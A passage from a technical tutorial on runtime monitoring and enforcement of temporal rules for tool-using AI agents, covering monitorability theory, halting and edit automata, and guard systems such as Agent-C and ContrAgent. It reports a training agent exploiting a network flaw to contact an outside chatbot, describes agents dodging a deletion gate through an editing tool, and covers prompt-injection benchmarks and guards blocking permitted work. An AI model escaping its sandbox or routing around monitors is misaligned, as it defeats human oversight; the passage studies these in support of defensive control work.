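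| settled (start) | settled | k left on *request*, otherwise settled | unknown |
| j left, for j from k down to 2 | settled | j − 1 left | unknown |
| 1 left | settled | violated | unknown |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

With k = 2, the prefix *request, look up, answer, request, pay, look up* takes the monitor through the states *2 left, 1 left, settled, 2 left, 1 left, violated*. A new request during the countdown does not restart it, because the oldest pending request has the earliest deadline and an answer that meets that deadline also settles the newer requests.

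The monitor has k countdown states plus settled and violated, for a total of k + 2 states. The Myhill–Nerode argument used for approvals that allow up to k deletions also shows that no smaller monitor reports every violation on time. Here runs of look-ups separate the prefixes, because the number of look-ups needed to break the rule depends on how many events are left in the countdown, and when no request is pending, no number of look-ups breaks it.

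If each request needed its own answer, the monitor would have to record which of the last k events were unanswered requests. There are at most 2ᵏ such patterns, or about 34 billion for k = 35, so finite memory would still be enough.

### A 35-second limit at OpenAI

OpenAI has set a deadline of this kind for its own research systems. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes the company's safeguards from training to public release. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, these include a limit of 35 seconds between an order to stop a research job and the end of the model's output (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). OpenAI's *Control Room* gives the same figure, measured from the "decision to intervene", for the central system that tracks and stops these jobs. The stop acts on the infrastructure that runs the model, so a researcher's program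 does not need its own stop function.

Suppose we monitor this limit with a log that has one entry per second, where *halt* replaces *request* and *stopped* replaces *answer*. With k = 35, the monitor has 37 states: one for when no halt order is outstanding, 35 for the countdown and one for a missed deadline. If none of the 35 entries after a halt order is *stopped*, the monitor reports a violation at the last of them. With one entry per second, the monitor can be off by up to a second when a stop comes close to the limit. Two entries per second would halve that error but require 72 states.

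A log that records only the agent's actions is not enough to detect a missed deadline if the agent hangs, because no new events arrive and the countdown stops. The office agent has the same problem if its deadline is a number of events. A clock that adds an *idle* entry to the log every second solves this, provided the clock does not depend on the agent.

### What the deadline gives up

Every trace that meets the deadline also satisfies the original rule, but the converse is false. An agent that always answers on the thirty-sixth event after a request misses the deadline for k = 35, although it answers every request. An agent that looks up one record before its first answer, two before its second, and so on also answers every request, but its delays eventually exceed any k, however large. An agent with finitely many states could do this only if it could also loop forever without answering.

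The deadline rule is a stricter demand that someone has chosen to make. The safety part of the request rule is the set of all traces, so it does not include a deadline. When the monitor reports a missed deadline, the agent may still have been going to answer, and a manager who cares only about eventually getting an answer would consider the report a false alarm. A larger k would produce fewer such reports, but the monitor would take longer to detect an agent that has stopped answering for good.

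OpenAI's system stores the results of its permission checks for a short time, and 日本時事新聞 reports that this delay accounts for the 35 seconds in the halt order and that OpenAI is working to reduce it to zero. The figure therefore reflects how quickly the infrastructure can stop a job, not how much harm a model could do in that time.

The event that starts the countdown matters as much as k. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and the company stopped the job two and a half hours later. The rule "every alert is eventually followed by a stop" allows that delay, and would also allow a delay of a year. A 35-second deadline starting at the alert would have expired more than two hours before the stop.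 OpenAI's limit starts at the halt order, so it does not cover the time people take to decide whether to give one. To limit that time too, the company would need another deadline, from the alert to the decision, with a k long enough for the reviewer to find out what the agent is doing.

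## Sandbox, staging, release: a rule that is neither safety nor liveness

Suppose the office agent also maintains the web form that staff use to submit requests, and keeps a separate log of this work. The log contains four kinds of event. A *sandbox* event is a change to the agent's private copy of the form, and a *staging* event is a change to a test copy that it shares with colleagues. A *release* puts the new form into use, and a *hotfix* changes the form that staff are already using.

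The manager allows only sandbox and staging work until the first release. The agent may also stay in the sandbox forever, because its experiments there affect nobody else. Once it has used the shared test copy, however, it must eventually release the form. In temporal logic the rule is

((sandbox ∨ staging) U release) ∨ G sandbox,

where ∨ means "or". Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart introduced a formula of this shape, and Amjad and colleagues use it as an example of a rule that is neither a safety property nor a guarantee property but still suits a monitor.

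### What no prefix reveals

An agent that works in the sandbox forever keeps the rule, but a hotfix could follow any prefix of its trace, so no prefix is good and the rule is not a guarantee property. An agent that makes one change in the sandbox and then works on staging forever breaks the rule, but no prefix of its trace is bad, because a release could still follow. The rule is therefore not a safety property. It is not a liveness property either, because a log that opens with a hotfix has already broken it.

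A verdict is still possible at every point. A prefix without a verdict contains only sandbox and staging events, so adding *release* makes it good and adding *hotfix* makes it bad. The monitor needs three states, one for each output, and has the same shape as the monitor for ¬delete U approve.

Two simpler rules have exactly the same monitor.

| Rule | *sandbox* forever | *staging* forever | Class |
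|---|---|---|---|
| (sandbox ∨ staging) U release | breaks it | breaks it | guarantee |
| ((sandbox ∨ staging) U release) ∨ G sandbox | keeps it | breaks it | neither |
| (sandbox ∨ staging) W release | keeps it | keeps it | safety |

The three rules differ only on traces that never contain a release or a hotfix, and on those traces the monitor outputs "unknown" forever. A deterministic Büchi automaton for the middle rule has to record whether any staging has occurred, but the monitor doesn't need to, because staging doesn't affect which verdicts can still follow.

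### Ugly prefixes

The output "unknown" can mean either that a verdict may still come or that none ever will. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart call a prefix ugly if no finite continuation makes it good or bad. The release rule has no ugly prefixes, but every prefix is ugly for the rule that every request eventually gets an answer.

In *Four-Valued Monitorability of ω-Regular Languages*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) also name the other undecided prefixes according to the verdicts that can still follow.

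| Undecided prefix | "Satisfied" can follow | "Violated" can follow | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | yes | no | "the agent answers at least once", before the first answer |
| negative | no | yes | the deletion rule, before any violation |
| neutral | yes | yes | the release rule, before any release or hotfix |
| ugly | no | no | "the agent answers infinitely often", at any time |

A finished monitor already contains this information. For each state that outputs "unknown", a graph search shows which verdicts the monitor can still reach. A developer knows not to write an alarm for a verdict that can never come, and a system that runs thousands of monitors can discard each one that enters an ugly state. Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Partial Monitoring*, propose monitors that explicitly give up when they enter such a state. Their example is a robot with limited computing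 power that inspects a nuclear facility. They argue that a rule with some ugly prefixes can still be worth monitoring, since the monitor may reach a verdict before it gives up.

Chen and colleagues also wrote a tool, Monic, and ran it on the 97 formulas that Bauer and colleagues had used to test their monitor construction. It found 55 with no ugly prefixes. Of these, 40 can yield only "violated", 6 only "satisfied" and 9 either. Bauer and colleagues had counted 54 by inspecting their monitors by hand. The formula they missed limits how often a lift may reach a floor between a call and the opening of its doors. Its monitor can report a violation only when the doors open, several states away from the start.

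### Three degrees of monitorability

Researchers use at least three definitions of a monitorable rule, which differ in how often they require a verdict.

| Degree | Requirement | A rule that meets it but not the next |
|---|---|---|
| weakly monitorable | at least one prefix is good or bad | "the first event is an approval, or the agent answers infinitely often" |
| monitorable | every prefix has a continuation that is good or bad | the release rule |
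| strongly monitorable | every trace has a prefix that is good or bad | none, as this is the strongest degree |

The first example is weakly monitorable because *approve* is a good prefix. A log that opens with *look up* satisfies the rule only if answers come infinitely often. No finite continuation can settle that, so *look up* is an ugly prefix. The request rule does not meet even the weakest requirement for monitorability.

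Part of the confusion about the word "monitorable" goes back to Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks, who in 2006 defined it only relative to a prefix. They called a rule monitorable after a prefix u if some continuation of u leads to a verdict. In *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019), Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues point out two ways to extend this definition to whole rules. Requiring a rule to be monitorable after some prefix gives weak monitorability, and requiring it after every prefix gives the middle degree. Most later work requires it after every prefix, although Aceto and colleagues think Pnueli and Zaks meant some prefix.

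The middle degree means that a verdict always remains possible, but it may never come. An agent that alternates between sandbox and staging forever breaks the release rule without ever triggering a verdict. Strong monitorability requires a verdict on every endless trace, but only rules about the start of the log achieve it. To see why, suppose a rule has undecided prefixes of every length. Because there are finitely many event names, we can build an endless trace one event at a time, always choosing an event that leaves undecided prefixes of every length ahead. No prefix of that trace is good or bad, so the rule is not strongly monitorable. Every strongly monitorable rule is therefore decided within some fixed number of events, as "the first event is a request" is decided after one.

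Diekert and colleagues show that if a rule of the middle degree has a finite-state monitor, the same continuation leads to a verdict after every prefix, which is more than the definition requires. The continuation can be built by going through the monitor's undecided states one at a time. It starts with events that lead from the first state to a verdict. If those events take the second state to one that is still undecided, we append events that lead from there to a verdict, and we do the same for each remaining state. Verdicts are final, so the added events don't change any already reached. With k undecided states, the continuation has at most k² events. For the release rule, the single event *release* is enough, and for the deletion rule, *delete, delete* is enough.

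### Distance and boundary

These definitions can also be stated in terms of distance. Let the distance between two different traces be 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of events they share before they first differ. Two traces that both begin *sandbox, sandbox* and then differ are at distance 1/4. The set of traces within distance 2⁻ⁿ of a trace t is called a ball, and it contains exactly the traces that begin with t's first n events. Each prefix therefore corresponds to a ball.

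A property P divides the space of traces into three regions:

- The interior contains the traces with a good prefix. All traces close enough to such a trace are in P.
- The exterior contains the traces with a bad prefix. All traces close enough to such a trace are outside P.
- The boundary contains the rest. However close we look, there are traces in P and traces outside it.

A monitor outputs "unknown" forever on the traces in a property's boundary. Safety properties are the closed sets of this space, which contain their whole boundary, and guarantee properties are the open sets, which contain none of it. The boundary of the release rule consists of all traces with only sandbox and staging events. The rule contains only one of these traces, *sandbox* forever, so it is neither a safety property nor a guarantee property.

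Amjad and colleagues characterise each degree of monitorability by the size of the property's boundary. A property is weakly monitorable if its boundary is not the whole space, monitorable if its boundary contains no ball, and strongly monitorable if its boundary is empty. A ball inside the boundary corresponds to an ugly prefix, because all continuations of that prefix remain undecided. Volker Diekert and Martin Leucker had found the characterisation of monitorable properties in 2014.

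A trace on the boundary of the release rule can leave the boundary at any step, but it can also stay on it forever. The boundary is like a line drawn on a sheet of paper, which contains no disc, however small.

### The Manna–Pnueli hierarchy

In 1990 Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli sorted temporal properties into six classes, which show how far monitoring extends beyond safety properties. In the table, p stands for any condition on the log up to the present event.

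| Class | Form | Example | Are all its members monitorable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| safety | G p | no refund ever | yes |
| guarantee | F p | at least one answer | yes |
| obligation | combinations of safety and guarantee | the release rule | yes |
| recurrence | G F p | infinitely many answers | no |
| persistence | F G p | only finitely many refunds | no |
| reactivity | combinations of recurrence and persistence | if requests come infinitely often, so do answers | no |

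"Combinations" here means finite combinations using "and" and "or". The release rule combines a guarantee property, (sandbox ∨ staging) U release, with a safety property, G sandbox. The request rule is a recurrence property because it holds exactly when there are infinitely many points in the log with no pending requests.

Each higher class includes the ones below it. Among ω-regular properties, deterministic Büchi automata define the recurrence properties, and the persistence properties are the complements of recurrence properties. The obligation properties are those that are both recurrence and persistence properties, and the reactivity class contains every ω-regular property.

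### Combining rules

All obligation properties are monitorable because "and", "or" and "not" preserve monitorability. Negating a rule turns its good prefixes into bad ones and vice versa, so a verdict stays possible.

For "and", suppose two rules are monitorable. Any prefix then has a continuation that settles the first rule. If that continuation violates the first rule, it also violates the combination. If it satisfies the first rule, some further continuation settles the second rule, and therefore the combination. "Or" needs no separate proof, since "P or Q" means the same as "not (not P and not Q)".

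The argument works for any finite number of rules but fails for infinitely many. For each i, the rule "the agent answers at least i times" is monitorable, because i more answers satisfy it. Together, these rules require infinitely many answers, and every prefix is ugly for that requirement.

Joining two weakly monitorable rules with "and" can produce a rule that is not weakly monitorable. The rule "the first event is an approval, or the agent answers infinitely often" is weakly monitorable, and so is the same rule with "is not an approval". Whatever the first event is, it satisfies one rule and leaves the other requiring infinitely many answers, so the combined rule has no good or bad prefixes. All three operations preserve strong monitorability.

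A monitorable policy can contain a part that no monitor can check, as the rule on requests and payments does. If the manager requires a fresh approval for every deletion and also infinitely many answers, no monitor can check the requirement on answers. The policy is monitorable only because two deletions in a row break the approval requirement after any prefix.

### Monitorable rules that are not obligations

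This last policy also bears on a disagreement in the literature over whether the monitorable properties are exactly the obligation properties. According to *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Bauer, 2010), Yliès Falcone, Jean-Claude Fernandez and Laurent Mounier first concluded in a 2009 technical report that they are, then corrected this in a conference paper the same year. Bauer, who considers only infinite traces, credits them with the result that every obligation property is monitorable, and gives a formula for a monitorable property that is not an obligation property.

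Amjad and colleagues describe a general way to construct such counterexamples and have checked their proofs in Isabelle. We can add an event *retire*, with which the manager shuts the agent down for good, and consider the rule "the agent answers infinitely often, or the manager retires it at some point". After any prefix, a *retire* event would satisfy the rule, so the rule is monitorable.

If the rule were an obligation property, it would remain one when we consider only traces without *retire*, because obligations are combinations of safety and guarantee properties, and both kinds keep their type on this smaller set. But on these traces the rule requires infinitely many answers, so every prefix is ugly, which is impossible for an obligation. The same argument applies to the policy on deletions and answers if we exclude traces that contain a deletion.

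*What can You Verify and Enforce at Runtime?* (Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, 2010) makes a second mistaken claim. It proposes an alternative definition of monitorability for properties that may contain finite as well as infinite traces, and claims that the monitorable properties are then exactly the safety properties, the guarantee properties or the union of the two, depending on which verdicts one wants. Aceto and colleagues refute this with the properties "the trace is finite" and "successes occur infinitely often", which meet the alternative definition but are neither safety nor guarantee properties. The error does not affect Bauer's result. For infinite traces and the usual definition, all obligation properties are monitorable and some monitorable properties are not obligations.

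The counterexample also exposes a weakness in the definition of monitorability. Diekert and colleagues observe that any rule becomes monitorable if we add an event that the rule forbids, even if that event never happens. For example, "the agent answers infinitely often and the log never contains a corrupted entry" is monitorable, but if the log is never corrupted, the monitor never reports anything. They find this puzzling and ask whether a more robust definition exists.

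One remedy is to count only the continuations that the system can produce. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, defines verdicts this way, by what an observer with a model of the system can know from the events so far. If a reliable model shows that the office agent never issues a hotfix and always releases a form after staging it, the first *staging* event already satisfies the release rule. If the model shows that the manager never retires the agent, the rule with *retire* can never receive a verdict, because only that event could settle it. This makes monitorability more informative, but it requires a model, and people often use monitoring because they do not have one.

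### How hard it is to find out

A developer would want to know whether a rule has ugly prefixes before building a monitor for it. Bauer gives a polynomial-time test for rules written as deterministic Büchi automata. The rule is monitorable if every reachable state has a path to a state from which the automaton accepts every trace, or to one from which it accepts none. The release rule passes this test. The two-state automaton for "answers infinitely often" fails because it has neither kind of state.

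The problem is harder for nondeterministic automata and formulas. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with memory polynomial in the input size, and EXPSPACE allows exponential memory. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it efficiently, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Diekert and colleagues give the following results.

| Input | Is it a safety property? | Is it a liveness property? | Is it monitorable? |
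|---|---|---|---|
| Büchi automaton | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| LTL formula | PSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete | PSPACE-hard, in EXPSPACE |

Bauer had also placed the last problem in PSPACE. The proof used an algorithm that searches for a prefix after which both the remaining rule and its negation are liveness properties. The proof relied on an earlier claim that testing a formula for liveness is in PSPACE. By June 2012, Bauer was warning colleagues that the published proofs of that claim were unconvincing. That year, Anca Muscholl and Igor Walukiewicz proved that testing for liveness is EXPSPACE-complete, and they published the proof with Diekert in 2015. Orna Kupferman and Gal Vardi proved the same result independently.

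The proof represents the computations of a machine with exponential memory as prefixes. After such a prefix, the set of marker events that occur infinitely often encodes a memory address in binary, and the trace satisfies the rule if the computation contains an error at that address. A correct accepting computation contains no errors, so no continuation of its prefix satisfies the rule. The rule is therefore a liveness property exactly when the machine does not accept its input.

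This encoding does not settle how hard monitorability is to decide. If a computation has an error at one address and none at another, the outcome depends on which markers keep recurring, and no finite continuation determines that. Such prefixes are ugly, and they exist whether or not the machine accepts. The exact complexity for formulas therefore remains open between the two bounds. Bollig still gives these bounds in lecture notes from April 2026.

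The gap hardly matters for short rules. Monic classified all 97 formulas in 0.07 seconds on an ordinary laptop, even though its method builds the whole monitor first and has a much worse upper bound than EXPSPACE.

### Presumptive verdicts

A monitor that outputs "unknown" for months gives the manager little to act on. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart therefore proposed RV-LTL, a variant of temporal logic that keeps the two final verdicts but replaces "unknown" with "presumably satisfied" or "presumably violated". To choose between these two, the monitor evaluates the formula as if the log were complete, so a later event can reverse either answer.

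On the prefix *sandbox, sandbox, staging, sandbox, release*, the monitor for the release rule outputs "presumably satisfied" twice, "presumably violated" twice, and then "satisfied". The manager can see from the change at the third event that the agent still has to release. To make this change, the monitor needs a fourth state that records whether staging has occurred. The only presumptive verdict is "presumably satisfied" for a safety property and "presumably violated" for a guarantee property, so for these two classes the new verdicts give no more information than "unknown".

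Higher in the hierarchy, presumptive verdicts can mislead. Amjad and colleagues give the example of a light that switches on or off at every step, with the rule that it must be on infinitely often. The light satisfies the rule, but the presumptive verdict depends only on the last observation, so it alternates forever between "presumably satisfied" when the light is on and "presumably violated" when it is off. A light that comes on once a year but is on when checked gets a better verdict than one that flashes every second but is off when checked.

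Aceto and colleagues note that if revocable verdicts count, every property is monitorable, including those on which no correct monitor ever reaches a final verdict. A presumptive verdict is therefore best read as a description of the log so far. For the request rule, "presumably violated" means only that a request is pending. An operator who stopped the agent at every "presumably violated" would stop it at its first *staging* event, before it could release the form.

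## Stopping or changing an action instead of reporting it

When a monitor reports an unapproved deletion, the file is already gone. Preventing the loss requires enforcement, which means stopping, suppressing or inserting events so that the resulting trace follows the rule. A monitor that enforces a rule must therefore see each event before that event takes effect.

### Blocking an unapproved deletion

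To make the three-state monitor for the deletion rule prevent violations, we drop its violated state, so that the unapproved state has no transition for *delete*. The monitor now checks each event before it happens. If the current state has a transition for the event, the monitor allows the event and updates its state. Otherwise, it halts the agent. On *approve, delete, delete*, it halts the agent before the second deletion. The log is then *approve, delete* followed by *idle* forever, which satisfies the rule.

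*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) calls such a machine a security automaton. One automaton in the paper stops a program from sending messages after it has read a file. Security automata may have infinitely many states, but Schneider expected the policies of real systems to need only modest memory.

The method works only if every action passes through the monitor and the agent can't alter the monitor's state. The event names must also cover every way of doing what the policy forbids. If the office agent can empty a file with an editing tool, the automaton never receives a *delete* event to block. Schneider gives the same warning about sending messages, since some of the ways a system allows it may be far from obvious.

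### Why halting enforces only safety rules

Schneider argues that a monitor whose only power is to halt its target can enforce nothing beyond safety properties. The monitor sees a single run and cannot see future events. If the events so far break the rule, it must halt the agent even if later events could repair the breach, because the agent might stop before they occur. So if the monitor rejects a finite trace, it also rejects every continuation. And since it can only halt an agent after finitely many events, every trace it rejects has a finite prefix that it rejects. Every violation therefore has a bad prefix, which is the definition of a safety property.

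Suppose a rule requires that every request eventually gets an answer. Halting the agent after *request, look up* leaves the request unanswered forever, but the agent may also never answer it if allowed to continue.

A halting monitor can still guarantee a rule that isn't a safety rule by enforcing a stricter safety rule. For the release rule, it could forbid staging, so that the agent stays in the sandbox until it releases the form. If we count a halted agent as staying in the sandbox, every trace this allows satisfies the release rule. But the agent can no longer test the form with colleagues. Schneider points out that, at the extreme, such a policy permits nothing.

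### Holding a payment until the agent confirms it

A monitor that can do more than halt its target can enforce more policies. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies edit automata, which can suppress an event the target proposes or insert one of their own. An edit automaton can delay an event by suppressing it and inserting it later.

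Suppose the office agent must eventually follow each payment with a *confirm*, which records that the amounts of all earlier payments match their invoices. The rule is G(pay → F confirm), which has the same form as the request rule, so no monitor can ever give a verdict on it. An edit automaton can enforce it by holding back each payment, and everything after it, until the agent proposes *confirm*.

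| Agent proposes | Held back | Resulting log |
|---|---|---|
| *look up* | nothing | *look up* |
| *pay* | *pay* | *look up* |
| *look up* | *pay, look up* | *look up* |
| *confirm* | nothing | *look up, pay, look up, confirm* |
| *pay* | *pay* | unchanged |
| *look up*, forever | *pay* and a growing list of look-ups | unchanged |

The second payment never gets a confirmation, so it never takes place. The log satisfies the rule whether or not a confirmation comes, so the automaton doesn't have to predict whether one will.

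Ligatti and colleagues require enforcement to be sound, meaning that the output always keeps the rule, and transparent, meaning that a trace that already keeps the rule comes out unchanged. Without transparency, a monitor that suppressed every payment would count as enforcing the rule. A halting monitor can also let each permitted event happen as soon as the agent proposes it. A monitor that holds events back cannot, because even a payment that the agent later confirms has to wait. For such a monitor, "unchanged" must mean that the whole trace has the same events in the same order, even if some happen later.

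Under these definitions, halting monitors enforce exactly the safety properties that an empty log satisfies and that a program can check on any finite trace. Edit automata also enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties. An infinite trace satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes would be acceptable if the agent stopped there. In the example, the acceptable prefixes are those with no unconfirmed payment. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties and some properties that are neither safety nor liveness.

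The method fails when obligations overlap without end. Suppose each payment to supplier A or B needs a confirmation from that supplier. In the trace *pay A, pay B, confirm A, pay A, confirm B, pay B, confirm A, …*, every payment is eventually confirmed, but at least one confirmation is always outstanding. The monitor can never safely release the held events, so it blocks a trace that obeys the rule. Ligatti and colleagues give this example with a program that opens and closes two resources.

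Even with one supplier, the list of held events can grow without limit, so no finite-state machine can carry out the method exactly. Letting look-ups through and holding only payments would save space, but it would change the order of events. Ligatti and colleagues also define a looser form of transparency, which requires only that the output be equivalent to the input. This form would allow the reordering if we treat the two orders as equivalent.

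### Actions that nobody can hold back

Holding an action back works only if the agent can carry on as though it had happened. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, see what the program does with the reply and then decide whether to send the email. Tool-using agents often face this problem because a language model usually reads the result of one call before choosing the next. If the monitor holds back a *look up*, the model has no result to use in choosing its next call.

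Inserting events has limits too. A monitor may lack the secret key that an action needs, or the insertion may defeat the purpose of the rule. For example, if the monitor inserted *confirm* after every payment, every log would comply even if no one had checked an invoice.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers gates that must decide on each tool call immediately, when calls cannot be undone. Such a gate cannot enforce the rule on payments and confirmations, because the confirmation may never come if it allows the payment, and it may block an agent that would have confirmed the payment if it doesn't. Ray proves that these gates can enforce only safety properties, and that letting them replace one call with another does not let them enforce any more properties.

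Text is easier to hold back than a payment because text has no effect until someone receives it. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) applies suppression to a model's streamed output. The monitor checks each piece of text before releasing it and withholds any piece that would complete a forbidden ordered pair.

### Events that a monitor can only observe

Halting monitors cannot enforce some safety rules because they cannot prevent the events that break those rules. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) divides events into controllable ones, which a monitor can prevent, and only-observable ones, which it cannot. The paper strengthens the definition of safety so that every violation must have a bad prefix that does not end with an only-observable event. Deciding whether a monitor can enforce a rule defined by a finite automaton is PSPACE-complete.

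In the office, the monitor can observe the manager's approvals but not control them. This does not matter for the deletion rule, because only a deletion can break it. Basin and colleagues give a similar example, in which nobody may log in for three time units after a failure. A monitor cannot prevent the failure, but it can refuse every login until that time has passed.

Their other example is a deadline, which requires a delivery within three time units of each request. The log contains a *tick* for each unit of time. After *request, tick, tick, tick*, the rule still holds, because a delivery can come before the next tick. If another tick comes first, the rule is broken. The monitor could not have prevented that tick, even by halting the system earlier, because time would have continued to pass. The deadline is therefore a safety property that a halting monitor can check but not enforce.

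The same is true of the office agent's deadline for answering requests if a clock adds the *idle* entries, because the monitor cannot stop the clock. Schneider notes that this changes if the deadline counts only the target's own steps. Halting the target then prevents it from taking the step that would break the rule, although the person who made the request still gets no answer.

A monitor may also be able to carry out the required action itself. OpenAI's central system, for example, stops research jobs directly, so it can meet the 35-second limit without the agent's cooperation.

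### Restricting what the model can call

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that blocks forbidden tool calls while the model is still generating them. Agent-C has a small language for rules about which calls must come before or after others. For example, a shop's customer-service agent may open an order only after it has looked up a customer and found that the customer owns the order. Rules can refer to the arguments and results of earlier calls, and to facts that Agent-C reads from the shop's database.

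When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the list of earlier calls and translates the list and the rules into a logical formula. An automated solver then looks for a continuation that satisfies all the rules. If it finds one, the call goes ahead; otherwise, Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again. For each retry, Agent-C can rewind an open-weight model's generation to the start of the call, but it has to resend the whole prompt to a model behind a commercial interface. If the model runs out of attempts, Agent-C records an error message in place of a call.

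Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. In the table, "done" means the agent completed the task without breaking a rule. With Agent-C, the agent followed the rules in every run.

| Model and domain | Kept the rules, unrestricted | Done, unrestricted | Done, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
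| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The evaluation of Agent-C also included 17 adversarial tasks written for each domain, in which the user wants something that the rules forbid. Without restrictions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what the user wanted in 29.4% of the adversarial retail runs. No model did so with Agent-C. The checks lengthened the average ordinary task with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds.

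The figure of 100% depends on what counts as compliance. Agent-C allows a call if some continuation would satisfy the rules, so it enforces only their safety part. If a rule requires the agent to close each file after opening it, opening a file is compliant even if the agent never closes it. When an agent tries to finish with a file still open, Agent-C ends the run with an error status, and the paper's compliance theorem does not cover such runs. The guarantee also assumes that the written rules match the operator's intentions, that Agent-C reads the tools' data correctly and that no other process changes that data. The solver's two-minute limit cannot cause a violation, because a call goes ahead only after the solver has found a continuation.

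### Supervising an agent with contracts

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system that checks each tool call after the model has written it and before it runs, so it does not need control over the model's generation. Each contract in ContrAgent has an assumption, which states what the agent's environment must provide, such as valid authorisation data, and a guarantee, which states what the agent must then do. Both are formulas in a temporal logic for finite traces, and each corresponds to a finite automaton. Counters outside the automata keep running totals, such as the number of transfers.

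If a call would permanently violate a contract, ContrAgent rejects it, removes it from the monitored trace and tells the model why, for example that it must check the refund policy first. An operator can instead have the system substitute a safe call or refer the decision to a person. A duty with no deadline stays pending until the session ends. ContrAgent then reminds the agent of it, and the contract fails if the agent still doesn't fulfill it.

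SOPBench is a benchmark of operating procedures in seven customer-service domains, with some tasks permitted and others forbidden. Xiao and colleagues ran 40 tasks per domain with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Setting | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| no procedure given | 91% | 32% | none |
| procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
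| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ContrAgent still blocked 98% of forbidden tasks, while the prompt alone blocked 45%. ContrAgent completed 68% of permitted tasks with this model, down from 90%, because a monitor cannot make the agent more capable.

These results depend on the contracts, which a language model drafted and people reviewed. Xiao and colleagues applied the contracts to 5,435 recorded runs with violations and detected about 75% of them. Correcting the most influential input to the checks raised this by only 0.3 percentage points, so they attribute the misses to gaps in the contracts. The system also relies on the agent's software to report events faithfully, and it cannot judge harm in free text.

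Checking contracts separately can also lead the agent into a dead end, as with the two incompatible demands on what must follow a refund. Each contract permits the first refund, but every possible call after it violates one of them. ContrAgent tests its library for conflicts by checking whether all the contracts can apply and hold together. This test misses the problem because a run without refunds satisfies both contracts. Agent-C's solver instead considers all the rules together before allowing a call.

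### The cost in legitimate work

SOPBench shows that a guard can block almost all forbidden tasks and still be of little use. The second model blocked forbidden tasks as well as ContrAgent did, but with it the agent could complete only 24% of the permitted ones.

Fixed rules can also block the wrong calls. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) added four simple checks to the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The tools in these tasks carry out forbidden changes without reporting an error. With the checks, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. Nearly all of the gain came from a check on cancellations, whose blocks were all correct. Only 5% of another check's blocks were correct.

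Some rules, such as a ban on emailing private data to unapproved recipients, require judgement to apply. Ray applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests, to gates that rely on an imperfect classifier. For any tolerated rate of missed violations, the information available to the gate sets a minimum rate of wrongly blocked actions. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and lowering that minimum requires better information.

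### What recorded traces leave out

Testing a gate on recorded runs is easy, but the agent in a recording cannot react to being blocked. Suppose two agents both delete a file without approval when nothing stops them. If a gate blocks the deletion, one asks the manager for approval, while the other empties the file with an editing tool that the gate does not cover. Their traces recorded without the gate are identical, so we cannot tell from those traces which agent the gate would make safe. Ray proves more generally that when blocking changes what an agent proposes next, traces recorded without the gate need not determine the trade-off between safety and usefulness.

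Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent by replaying recordings from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails and other tool results. Across 22 models, the share of successful attacks fell from 18.0% to 5.3%. When ContrAgent blocked a call, the replay ended, and they counted the attack as stopped and the user's task as failed. A live agent might have gone on to finish the task in a permitted way or carry out the attack by another route, so the true rates of completed tasks and successful attacks could both be higher.

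The same uncertainty affects the analysis of recorded runs from τ²-bench. The benchmark's policies forbid a model to write to the user and call a tool in the same turn, but Claude 3.7 did this in 97–99% of the runs that reached the right outcome. A gate that enforced the rule would have interrupted almost all of these runs, but the recordings cannot show whether the model would then have sent the message and the tool call in separate turns.

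Live tests show that agents do not always recover from a blocked action. In SOPBench's healthcare domain, the share of permitted tasks completed fell from 90% to 83% with ContrAgent because the agent did not try again after a block, even though it had received an explanation and was free to retry. Reddy and colleagues found that on the tasks where their checks blocked a call, the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, but two-thirds of the runs still failed.

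## Refunds never exceed approvals: a rule that needs counting

ContrAgent keeps running totals in counters outside its automata. For some rules, no monitor can do without such a counter.

Suppose the manager approves refunds in advance. Each approval allows one refund and doesn't expire. The rule is that, at every point in the log, the number of refunds so far must not exceed the number of approvals. We call the number of approvals minus the number of refunds the agent's credit.

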